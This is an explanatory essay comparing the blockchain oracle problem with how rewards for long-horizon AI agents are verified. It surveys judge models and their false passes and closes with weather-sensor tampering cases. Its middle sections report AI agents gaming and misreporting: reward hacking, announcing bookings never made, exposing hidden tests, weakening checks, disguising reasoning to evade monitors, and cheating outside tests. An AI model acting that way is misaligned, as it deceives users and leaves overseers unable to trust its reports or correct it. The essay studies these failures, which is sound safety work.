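# The oracle problem and the verification of rewards for AI agents

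## What the oracle problem and reward verification have in common

The oracle problem is the difficulty of making a system act on the truth when it receives only reports. The name comes from blockchains, where programs pay out money based on what somebody reports about the outside world. People who train AI agents face a version of the same problem, because training reinforces whatever a checking program, a judge model or a person scores as a success, and the score may be wrong.

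In both the oracle problem and reward verification, a report triggers an automatic consequence, and there is something to gain from a false report. For example, a contract might pay £1,000 if a certain airport records 20°C on a certain day. A program receives the temperature over the network, compares it with 20 and transfers the money without human review. If the reported temperature is false, the bettor can collect on a colder day. Similarly, a company might train an AI agent to book flights through travel websites. A checker returns a 1 if it finds the requested booking and a 0 if it does not, and training then makes the behaviour that earned a 1 more likely. If the checker wrongly reports a booking, the agent receives a 1 without having booked the flight.

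### Smart contracts, oracles and prediction markets

A blockchain is a ledger with no central owner, and many computers each store an identical copy of it. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that moves money automatically once its conditions hold. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes such a contract as an agreement, escrow agent and court combined. That is roughly accurate, because the parties lock in their money beforehand and have no one to appeal to afterwards.

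The program can't look up the temperature on a website because every computer on the network has to get the same result when it reruns the program, including one that joins ten years later. Otherwise, the copies of the ledger wouldn't stay identical. Websites change, go offline and show different things to different visitors. Sztorc (2017) said in a conference talk, *The Oracle Problem*, that anyone can check what Google returns today, but nobody can go back and check what it returned yesterday. A smart contract therefore works only with data already on the ledger, so somebody has to put the airport's temperature there. An oracle is a service that does this by reporting facts from outside a blockchain to a smart contract.

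Entries on the ledger are also very hard to reverse. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin on finance built from smart contracts, gives the example of a contract that makes daily payments for a year based on one city's temperature on a single date. The contract keeps paying even if someone discovers the next morning that the reading was false.

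The public sees most of this in prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens. The market pays according to its resolution, the final decision on what happened. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 185,550 questions on Polymarket, a large prediction market. Polymarket relies on an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it in time. Anyone who proposes or disputes an answer posts a bond, money they lose if the oracle rejects their claim. Nechepurenko found 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, so about 99 in 100 proposed answers went unchallenged.

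Here, "oracle" does not mean the hypothetical device in computability theory, the standard by which a software test passes or fails, or an AI that only answers questions.

### Rewards, verifiers and long tasks

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system's weights to make the steps that led to high rewards more likely. Over many thousands of attempts, the system drifts towards whatever scores well. The designers write the scoring method, or delegate it, without ever writing down the behaviour they want.

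The verifier is whatever decides the reward. It can be a test, a check of a database's final state, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades the work. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, calls verifiers exact in mathematics and code and treats them as proxies everywhere else. Calling them exact is generous for code, since a test suite covers only the cases that someone thought of. The gap between a proxy and the real objective usually isn't measured, and without that measurement, nobody can tell whether a rising reward comes from improvement at the task or from reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. A false positive is a failed or dishonest attempt that the verifier passes as a success.

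Long tasks widen the gap. A long-horizon agent works through many steps, often for hours, before its result is judged. The full record of its steps on one task is its trajectory, and a single score at the end may have to cover hundreds of steps. The result also tends to be in someone else's system, such as an airline's or a bank's, which the verifier can check only through records. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. A flight booking is harder to verify than the answer to a maths problem with a known solution.

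### From the fact to the decision

Both cases can be divided into the same four parts. The *fact* is what the payment or reward is supposed to depend on, here the air temperature at the airport or whether the traveller has a seat on the right plane. The *source* is the instrument, market, record or witness that shows the fact, here a thermometer or a reservation record. The *report* is what an attester takes from the source and passes on. An attester is the person, machine or organisation whose report the system treats as the fact. The *decision* applies a rule to the report and triggers the consequence. In training, a single verifier program often produces both the report and the decision, so the two are easy to confuse.

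Blockchain researchers divide the process more finely. *SoK: Oracles from the Ground Truth to Market Manipulation* (Eskandari et al., 2021), a survey of 17 oracle systems, distinguishes the ground truth, the data sources, the "feeders" who carry data to the blockchain, the selection of those feeders, the aggregation of their answers, and a dispute phase. The first two correspond to the fact and the source. Feeders and their selection are part of the report, and aggregation and disputes are part of the decision.

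Each stage can fail while the other three work perfectly.

| What fails | The airport contract | The flight-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The airport reaches 20°C, but the buyer wanted cover for a hillside farm that stayed cold. | The agent books exactly the flight in the task, but the task names the wrong week. |
| Source | The air stays at 17°C while somebody warms the thermometer. | No seat exists, but the agent has altered the reservation record that the checker reads. |
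| Report | The thermometer shows 17°C and the attester, bribed or careless, sends 20. | The record shows no booking, but a judge model passes the attempt on the strength of the agent's closing message. |
| Decision | The attester correctly sends 19.6 and the contract rounds it up. | The checker correctly finds a booking for the wrong date, and the rule asks only whether a booking exists. |

Interference with the source is called measurement tampering when it changes what the instruments show instead of the thing they measure. Relaying the data honestly afterwards does not correct it. *Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles* (Caldarelli, 2023) reports that Oraclize, an early service that fetched web data for smart contracts, offered evidence that its data matched the source exactly and at first called this an "honesty proof". The company soon changed the name to "authenticity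 proof" because it could not control the reliability of the source and the old name promised too much.

Adding attesters doesn't help much here either. If ten of them read the same warmed thermometer, all ten send 20. This is correlated error, which means that several attesters are wrong on the same cases, whether or not they conspired.

A task that names the wrong week causes real harm, and the later stages won't catch the error. People are still most likely to dispute the fact row, because such a task looks like a bad instruction rather than a failure of checking, and that objection seems partly fair. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal from a company that wants to provide clearing for payments by AI agents, starts from cases like this, including an agent that buys nonrefundable tickets for the wrong week. The agent had permission, the payment was valid, and the merchant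 delivered what the agent ordered, but the customer still lost out. The proposal therefore separates whether an agent was allowed to act, what it did, and whether what it did met the obligation.

Prediction markets have a similar problem with wording. Nechepurenko argues that the question, the source and the rule for odd cases must all refer to the same proposition, so an accurate feed is not enough for event questions. Keeping all three consistent takes work. Nechepurenko recorded 1,570 updates to the rules of Polymarket questions, nearly all of them clarifications from the questions' creators. In 1,426 of 1,711 pairings of a clarification with an oracle request, the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone proposed an answer.

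### Who has drawn the comparison

Caldarelli traces the blockchain use of the word "oracle" to Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, who added it to a wiki page in July 2011. In Hearn's example, a grandfather leaves bitcoins to his grandson in a will. The network cannot detect a death, so a trusted server has to confirm it and sign. Hearn told Caldarelli that the term came from cryptography and was a metaphor. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, had already warned Hearn that outside data might differ from one computer to the next and split the ledger in two.

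Sztorc's 2017 talk is mostly about money. Arthur and Beatrix bet on the Brexit referendum and put their stakes, £1,000 in all, in a box that a program controls. If they disagree about who won, Charles breaks the tie. Arthur can now offer Charles up to £1,000 to name the wrong winner. Sztorc argues that this temptation is inherent, that it is at least as large as the sum the oracle controls, and that appointing Charles only moves it from Arthur to Charles. If reporters instead compete for customers, a liar forfeits future fees. Sztorc thought this better but too uncertain, because a market can suddenly become popular and raise the prize for lying, a rumour can wipe out a reporter's expected future income, or the reporter may want to retire. The talk is about blockchains and does not discuss AI.

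In a short passage of *The Agent Economy* headed "The Oracle Problem 2.0", Xu asks how an AI agent could prove to a blockchain, with no human in between, that it has done something in the physical world, such as delivering goods or maintaining equipment. Existing oracles rely on human-run feeds or trusted third parties. Xu argues that these fail when agents check other agents, because the verifier may itself be an automated system that nobody can sue. Xu calls for new kinds of oracle but doesn't design one. The passage also concerns payment, but it doesn't discuss training.

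*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) examines schemes for paying agents in which a third agent, the evaluator, inspects the work before a contract releases the money. The evaluator has the same role as Charles, and the survey lists bribery of the evaluator and collusion with the seller among the threats. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the bonds and challenges used in blockchains to arbitrary tasks. The bond multiplied by the estimated chance of an error should exceed the cost of a challenge, so that looking for mistakes is profitable.

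The Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* makes a stronger claim, though the foundation has an interest in it. It holds that checking agents has the "same shape" as a problem that Arbitrum, a blockchain network, has already solved. Arbitrum's method determines which of two computers ran a computation correctly by narrowing their disagreement to a single step. This is useful, but it doesn't establish whether an agent booked a flight, because a judge model can run exactly as specified and still be wrong about the booking.

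On the training side, the link is little more than a remark. Beren Millidge, in *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), criticised idealised designs for AI agents that assume a "utility oracle", a built-in function that gives every possible course of events a consistent value. In August 2026, in a footnote to an essay on reward hacking, Millidge asked what a verifier is if not a very crude utility oracle. The idea is that a verifier checks only whether the answer is right, whereas the ideal function would score everything we care about, so the verifier can't distinguish an honest solution from a stolen one. Millidge is referring to an all-knowing oracle rather than a blockchain oracle, and the essay goes on to compare reward checking with a court of law.

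*Quick question re. the intersection of EA, AI, and crypto*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about whether blockchain oracles could keep AI systems aligned with what is happening in the world. That concerns the data an AI uses to make decisions, whereas a reward shapes how the system develops.

### The argument in three premises

Put together, these pieces suggest an argument that none of them spells out:

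1. Both systems act on reports, not on the facts themselves.
2. Those who gain from a false report can influence what the report is.
3. So the defences and failures known from one system should inform the other.

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) puts it most strongly, saying that an oracle creates truth instead of transferring it, because smart contracts treat whatever enters the blockchain as true. Similarly, the weight update treats an attempt that scored 1 as a success, whatever happened at the airline. Both cases have similar exceptions. A contract that depends only on balances already on the ledger needs no oracle, and when the task is to write a mathematical proof, a computer can check the proof itself line by line instead of relying on an outside record. One difference is that a laboratory can throw away a training run, though only if it discovers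 that the verifier was bad, whereas the temperature contract keeps paying.

Premise 2 needs more care. On a blockchain the gain is money, and it is usually compared with the cost of corruption, which is what it would cost to make the attesters give a false answer. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) states the usual condition that an attack should cost more than it brings in. Many systems raise the cost by requiring attesters to lock up a stake, and the system can take away ("slash") part of it after a wrong report. The condition often fails in practice. Duley and colleagues cite a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which cost decentralised finance $403.2 million.

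Bribery is a poor description of what happens in training, because the agent has no bet on the outcome and can't spend its reward. Training instead makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. If the agent stumbles on a false positive, it will produce more of them, whether or not it has anything like an intention to cheat. But the agent may be able to influence the report more easily than Arthur can in Sztorc's bet, where he has to find Charles and make an offer. The agent already writes the closing message that the judge model reads, and it sometimes works in the same files that the checker inspects.

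I expect most of the disagreement to be about premise 3, which doesn't follow from the other two alone. A defence carries over only if the conditions that make it work exist in both settings. Bonds, for example, deter only people who would mind losing the money. Several of Sztorc's difficulties arise because attesters on a blockchain are anonymous and can return under a new name after cheating, whereas a laboratory picks its own verifiers, knows which model it is running and can rerun or replace it. Failures may carry over more easily than defences, since a tampered record can lead to a wrong payout from a contract and a wrong reward in training in much the same way. The pressure on the verifier is also more persistent in training. A bettor has one day and one thermometer to tamper with, while an agent may be scored by the same verifier thousands of times, and each false positive it finds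 makes the next one more likely.

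## How rewards for long tasks are checked

Training an agent requires a reward for every attempt, and even a modest run can involve 50,000 attempts. People can't review them all, so laboratories leave most of the checking to programs and judge models. These verifiers differ mainly in what information they can access. A verifier given only the agent's final message can't detect that a claimed flight booking never happened, but it might if it could query the airline's reservation records.

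### The kinds of verifier

An *executable test* runs what the agent produced and compares the result with an expected one. To check a sorting program, a test might supply a shuffled list and check whether the program returns it in order. The test doesn't show how the program arrived at its output, so a program that stores the expected answers instead of sorting also passes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists such hard-coded answers among the ways agents often cheat.

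A *final-state check* inspects what the agent leaves behind, such as the contents of a file or the rows of a database. These checks are precise and repeatable, but somebody has to write one for each task, which is hard when a task has several good outcomes. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, give the example of a valid spreadsheet whose records appear in a different order. A check also misses whatever it doesn't read. For example, a check that a booking exists with the right name and date won't detect that the agent booked the seat twice.

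Comparing the whole database before and after the attempt would reveal the second booking, but outsiders can't usually inspect a real company's database. For *Fara-1.5*, a Microsoft project to train web-browsing agents, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore built six imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. After each attempt, a program lists every database row that changed, and a judge model decides whether the changes are exactly those the task required. If the task is only to answer a question, the answer has to match one computed in advance. The team prefers these sites to live ones whenever a task allows it, partly because the labels are less noisy than those of a judge working from screenshots, though they don't say how much less. The reward still depends on a judge model's reading of the changes, and an agent that could edit the records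 directly might pass by measurement tampering.

A *judge model reading the trajectory* receives some mix of screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning. It can judge tasks for which nobody has written a check, but it can't see anything the agent never displayed. If the agent saves a file and doesn't reopen it, the screenshots don't show what is in the file.

A *judge model with tools* can look for evidence itself. Some of these judges search the recording, choosing which screenshots or log entries to open instead of receiving everything at once. Others operate the computer after the agent has finished, for instance by opening the saved file. Searching the recording can turn up a detail that a quick reading would miss, but a judge can find things that never appeared on screen only by using the computer.

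A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one task, which a judge model or a person scores one by one. It organises the verdict but adds no evidence, and its scores can measure something other than success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a process score as the points an agent earned divided by the points available on the criteria that applied. A separate yes-or-no outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

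*People* can apply common sense to all of this, but they usually look at the same recording as a judge model, and they are slow. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), labelling 1,019 trajectories took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes each.

### Judges that read a recording

Sun and colleagues had agents from four model families attempt tasks on websites, phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. Three people independently labelled every attempt, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The team then gave 27 models the last five screenshots of each attempt and the text of every step, and asked them whether the agent had succeeded.

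The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict 89.7% of the time, but only 69.7% of the time on a subset of 284 difficult cases. About 70% of the attempts in that subset were failures, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about as well. Some cheaper models accepted nearly everything. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, caught 1.5% of the difficult failures.

Across all the judges, wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task, often one that the agent had said was done.

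To find out why, the team removed parts of the evidence. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered 5–7% of verdicts, no more than the 6–9% that change when the same judge runs again with some randomness. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions altered 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative more than on the screen. That seems only partly right, because removing the reasoning while keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. The judges therefore get much of their information from the list of clicks and keystrokes, which is harder to embellish than a closing message.

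*AgentHorizon* tests whether judges notice small departures from an instruction. People wrote pairs of closely related tasks and recorded themselves completing both. Lù and colleagues then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that competent work was matched with a request it didn't satisfy. In one case, the instruction was to put a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as asked. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps.

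The swap makes successes and failures look equally finished, which removes an easy clue. Without the instructions, one model called 98.9% of the recordings successful. In another trial, a judge that saw the instruction and only the final screenshot scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing (50%), because the evidence was somewhere in the middle of the recording.

Tools for searching the recording helped some models and hurt others. On the 528 hardest items, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once and 80.9% when it could search. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model, fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. These scores average the accuracy on successes and on failures, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The two set-ups also differed in how they handled screenshots and long inputs, and Lù and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.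 With search, GPT-5.5 still rejected 28% of the successes in this set and passed 10% of the failures.

In these failures, the agent honestly carried out the wrong request. None of them involve an agent that crashes, loops or misreports what it did, so the scores may poorly predict how well a judge evaluates an agent in training.

### Rubrics and the people they are measured against

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, which splits judging into many smaller steps. One model call writes the rubric from the task alone. In early versions the same call wrote and scored the rubric, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Other calls rate every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and pass on only the most relevant. The verifier scores the attempt once from the action log and once with the screenshots, because a claim that appears in the log but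 not on the screen may be invented. Another step checks for unrequested side effects, such as an item left in a shopping basket. Verifying a typical attempt with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

The team compared its outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of web tasks. The first had 140 attempts labelled by Microsoft's experts, and the second had 106 labelled by outside annotators.

| Verifier | Failures passed, Microsoft labels | Failures passed, outside labels | Successes rejected, outside labels |
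|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 8% | 31% |

The 8% is a better estimate than the figure from the 140 attempts, which the team also used to tune the verifier. Both older judges ran on older models, but they still did worse when run on the Universal Verifier's model. With that model, WebVoyager's judge passed 28% of the failures in the outside set. Because the Universal Verifier is strict, it also rejects nearly a third of the real successes. In training, these rejections waste good examples but don't reinforce failures.

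Human labels are an uncertain standard. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.53–0.57 between the outside annotators and 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and their combined labels. The verifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a fairly low standard here because their own agreement was only moderate.

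Some of the human labels were probably wrong. The outside annotators judged each attempt on their own, then saw the verifier's reasoning and changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had passed an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. In another task, the agent had applied all the right filters to a search for the cheapest used Porsche but picked one that wasn't the cheapest. People may also defer to a detailed explanation, so some of the 31 changes may not be corrections. An expert on the team also re-examined 30 attempts that human labellers had marked as successes in an older benchmark, AgentRewardBench, and rejected 8. If human labellers tend to be lenient, some of the "successes" that the Universal Verifier rejected were failures.

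The choice of score for selecting training data also matters. For live websites, *Fara-1.5* trains on an attempt only if the Universal Verifier gives it a process score of at least 0.8 and it passes checks on efficiency and on asking the user before irreversible steps. Judged by the outside annotators' labels, the process score passed 20% of the attempts that people considered poorly executed, compared with 8% for the outcome verdict. The process score can also pass an attempt that produced nothing for the user because a website blocked the agent.

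### Going back to the source

A judge can get around the limits of a recording by inspecting the computer itself. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two models. A judge lists what must be true for the task to have succeeded and marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any condition is unresolved, a second model, the probe, operates the computer to check it and reports back. The judge then gives a verdict or asks for another look, with at most two looks in all.

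On 414 attempts at desktop tasks, the trained judge's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's own checking programs 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% with it. Choosing what to inspect mattered more than the judge's size. When a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes is enough to show that the attempt failed, but GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the judge, asked for a comparison of every slide and ended without a verdict. Untrained judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 all scored 68–70% on average across desktop, mobile and web tasks. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 74.1%.

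These figures measure agreement with programs rather than people, and the programs also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges' verdicts on desktop tasks differed from those of existing benchmarks' checkers about a quarter of the time, and either the judge or the checker may be wrong. A live inspection is also hard to repeat, because probing changes the computer's state and running the agent again may not reproduce the state it left the first time. Smart contracts have a similar problem with websites that change.

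In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) go further in separating a claim from its evidence. In SAURON, their system at the data company Scale AI, an investigator model searches both the final state and the record of the agent's actions. It must cite the source of each fact it relies on, such as a bank balance of $200. A separate component retrieves the cited passage and rejects the claim if the balance there is $250. The investigator can support a verdict only with claims that pass this check.

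The team tested SAURON on 100 attempts at personal-assistant tasks, with 2,586 human-labelled criteria. It scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. The best alternative, Gandalf, scored 0.92. The team then planted faults, including fabricated claims and changes that never took effect, in 637 attempts. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the untouched versions. When Gandalf also received the full record of actions, it caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

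Most of SAURON's advantage seems to come from the information it is given. Removing the record of actions lowered its F1 by 0.15, while switching off the check on claims lowered it by only 0.03. The planted faults also came from the designers. SAURON hasn't yet been used as a reward in training, where an agent would have many chances to find faults that nobody planted.

SAURON's judgments differed from people's on 65 criteria. In all but three cases, the cause was a different reading of the criterion, usually because SAURON applied the wording more literally. Better evidence doesn't settle such disputes, which resemble arguments over the wording of prediction-market questions.

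### When most attempts fail

Long tasks often produce far more failures than successes, so a large share of a verifier's passes can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. A verifier that passes 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures will pass 90 successes and 45 failures, so one in three of its passes is false.

In general, if a share *p* of attempts succeed, and the verifier passes a share *s* of successes and *f* of failures, then the false share of its passes is

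(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*].

If an agent succeeds on only 1% of its attempts, 85% of the passes from the same verifier are false. This is a realistic concern early in training on a hard task, when an agent rarely succeeds.

The next table applies this formula to error rates that Rosset and colleagues, Lù and colleagues and Sun and colleagues measured.

| Verifier and test set | Successes passed | Failures passed | False share of passes if 10% succeed | False share of passes if 50% succeed |
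|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| Universal Verifier, outside labels | 69% | 8% | 51% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, *OSReward* | 91% | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools, hardest *AgentHorizon* items | 72% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, outside labels | 88% | 60% | 86% | 41% |

So even with a good judge, half the attempts it passes could be failures. This estimate is probably too high for an agent that rarely succeeds, because many of its failures will be obvious, such as running out of steps, and a judge should catch those more easily than the failures in these test sets. But a laboratory can't work out the share of wrong passes from a published accuracy score alone. It also needs the agent's real success rate on the laboratory's own tasks, which is what the verifier is supposed to measure.

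The cost of better judges limits how much they can help. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 verdicts, enough for a single modest training run, would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Their small judge, which they trained on verdicts that several strong models agreed on, would cost $68, but it matched the human labels on only 60.2% of the difficult cases.

### Why training finds the errors

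The harm from false passes depends on whether they are random. If the 5% in the worked example is pure chance, every failed attempt is equally likely to pass. A failure then earns 0.05 on average and a success earns 0.9, so training still pushes the agent towards success, though with more noise.

Now suppose that all 45 false passes come from one behaviour, such as announcing a booking that the agent never made. The false positive rate is still 5%, but the announcement receives a reward of 1 every time. Honest work on the same task succeeds about one time in ten and receives an average reward of roughly 0.09, about one-eleventh as much. The false announcement also works on tasks the agent can't do. Reinforcement makes it more frequent, which raises the verifier's error rate. If half of all failed attempts ended this way, the verifier would pass at least half of the failures, even though the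 verifier itself hadn't changed. An error rate measured before training therefore describes the verifier only on the attempts that the agent was making at the time.

The errors of judge models look more like the second case. They are concentrated in unfinished tasks that the agent reports as complete, and different judges tend to err on the same trajectories. Training can reinforce these false reports even if the agent produces them only occasionally. Filtering has a milder version of the problem. *Fara-1.5* uses its verifiers to choose examples for a model to imitate, so the model learns from any failed attempts they wrongly pass. But the model isn't rewarded for passing the verifiers, so training doesn't directly push it to find more of their errors.

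A harmless case at OpenAI shows how a reward can teach a behaviour nobody intended. According to Rogero, the company trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "nerdy" personality, and the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and the habit spread when its outputs were used to train later models.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, found more direct evidence that training shifts an agent's attention to the grader. They fine-tuned the model o3 on statements about what users wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested it where the two conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

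Adding another check to the reward can lead models to evade the check rather than stop cheating. Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning can catch many cheats, since agents often describe what they are about to do. The reasoning is useful evidence partly because it does not affect the reward. Rogero notes that when researchers made a monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models could learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating.

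An imperfect reward can still improve an agent. Wang and colleagues trained an agent with their judge's verdicts as the reward, although those verdicts agreed with the benchmark's checkers only 81.4% of the time during the run. The share of tasks that the agent could solve at least once in four tries, as measured by the checkers, rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. The same judge without its special training produced a smaller gain, to 45.7%. The gains were modest, and a longer run would give the agent more time to find the judge's weak points.

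Learning to reward hack can also make a model behave worse outside the task. Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One remedy was to tell the model during training that the hacks were acceptable, so that using them no longer meant disobeying. Rogero describes this remedy as more successful than other mitigations, but says that it has known gaps and that there is no good explanation of why it works.

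### How common reward hacking is

MIRI has a stake in the answer because it argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. But Rogero's September 2026 review mostly collects measurements by others. The measurements are of different things, so they shouldn't be averaged.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack, successfully or not, in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. It judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Cursor used a judge model for this audit, so the 63% figure is also subject to that model's errors. Retrieving a fix counts as cheating here because the benchmark is meant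 to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself, though looking one up would be sensible for a programmer at work.

Asking agents not to cheat doesn't reliably reduce cheating. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when told not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt forbade reward hacking by name, and 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer would have intended. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences between them may be due to chance, but the high rate under every prompt is less likely to be.

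It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks, found the same pattern, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses long coding tasks, found less reward hacking in more capable models, possibly because models rarely cheat on tasks they can solve. This explanation fits the results of a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which some models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. If so, better models would cheat less on any fixed set of tasks, but the problem would return as laboratories moved on to harder ones.

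Cheating also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of people using coding agents and looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports high rates of both and says nearly 2% of the cases were severe. In an extreme case, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set.

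Cheating makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it exposed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR did not consider the resulting figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

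Such figures are unstable because they depend on how the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating runs count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. None of the three is clearly right, because a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

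## Sensors and tampered measurements

If somebody has altered the airline's records, a verifier that reads and reports them accurately can still reward an agent that failed. Some of the best-documented cases of measurement tampering come from weather stations and pollution monitors, where nearby instruments showed roughly what the corrupted one should have read.

### The temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport

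Until 19 April 2026, Polymarket settled its bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using one station at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to the national weather service, Météo-France. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the recorded temperature jumped by about 4°C and 5°C. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the station reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and cooled to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C within 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. On both days the spike became the official high.

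According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, one account won nearly $14,000 on 6 April from a $735 bet on 21°C. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, give the winning temperature as 22°C, and Euronews (2026) reported a profit of almost €30,000 for one user that day. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who made a profit of $21,398 from a $119 bet on the temperature for 15 April. A share paying $1 therefore cost about half a cent, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 180 that 18°C would not be the day's high. The air was already cooling and the bet looked almost certain to lose, so a few minutes of false readings could be worth a lot of money.

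Traders and amateur meteorologists noticed the readings and questioned them on a French weather forum. Météo-France's technicians then inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system. The agency told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no matching spike on 15 April at any other station in the area.

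The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. In July the regulator said only that sensors "may have been hacked". It also noted that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its users in France, which presumably makes it harder to connect a winning account to a person. At the end of August, Météo-France said the investigation was still going on, as Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reported.

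The spikes and the winning bets are therefore on record, but the tampering remains an allegation. The allegation is strong because the agency found physical signs of tampering on the instrument and the neighbouring stations showed nothing unusual. The popular story about a hair dryer began as speculation on the forum. The evidence against any particular bettor is weaker. The trader who won on 15 April bet 20 times their usual amount and later deleted the account, but someone who had noticed the first spike could also have made a cheap bet on another.

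The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than double the usual volume for each. The risk extended beyond bettors to pilots and air traffic controllers, who use the same station's readings for take-offs and landings.

Polymarket responded by switching to a station at Paris-Le Bourget airport, so the bets still depend on a single station. Kalshi, a rival prediction market, made a more useful change in August by having The Weather Company compare readings with nearby stations and weather models before contracts are settled. An isolated spike is much less likely to pass that check, but the company may also reject an unusual reading that is true, for example when a thunderstorm cools one airport and misses the next.

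### The air monitors in Xi'an

A court in the Chinese city of Xi'an established that employees of the environmental protection bureau in Chang'an district had tampered with air-quality equipment. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that they did so 28 times in February and early March 2016. They stuffed cotton into the samplers, which filtered out particles before the instruments could measure them.

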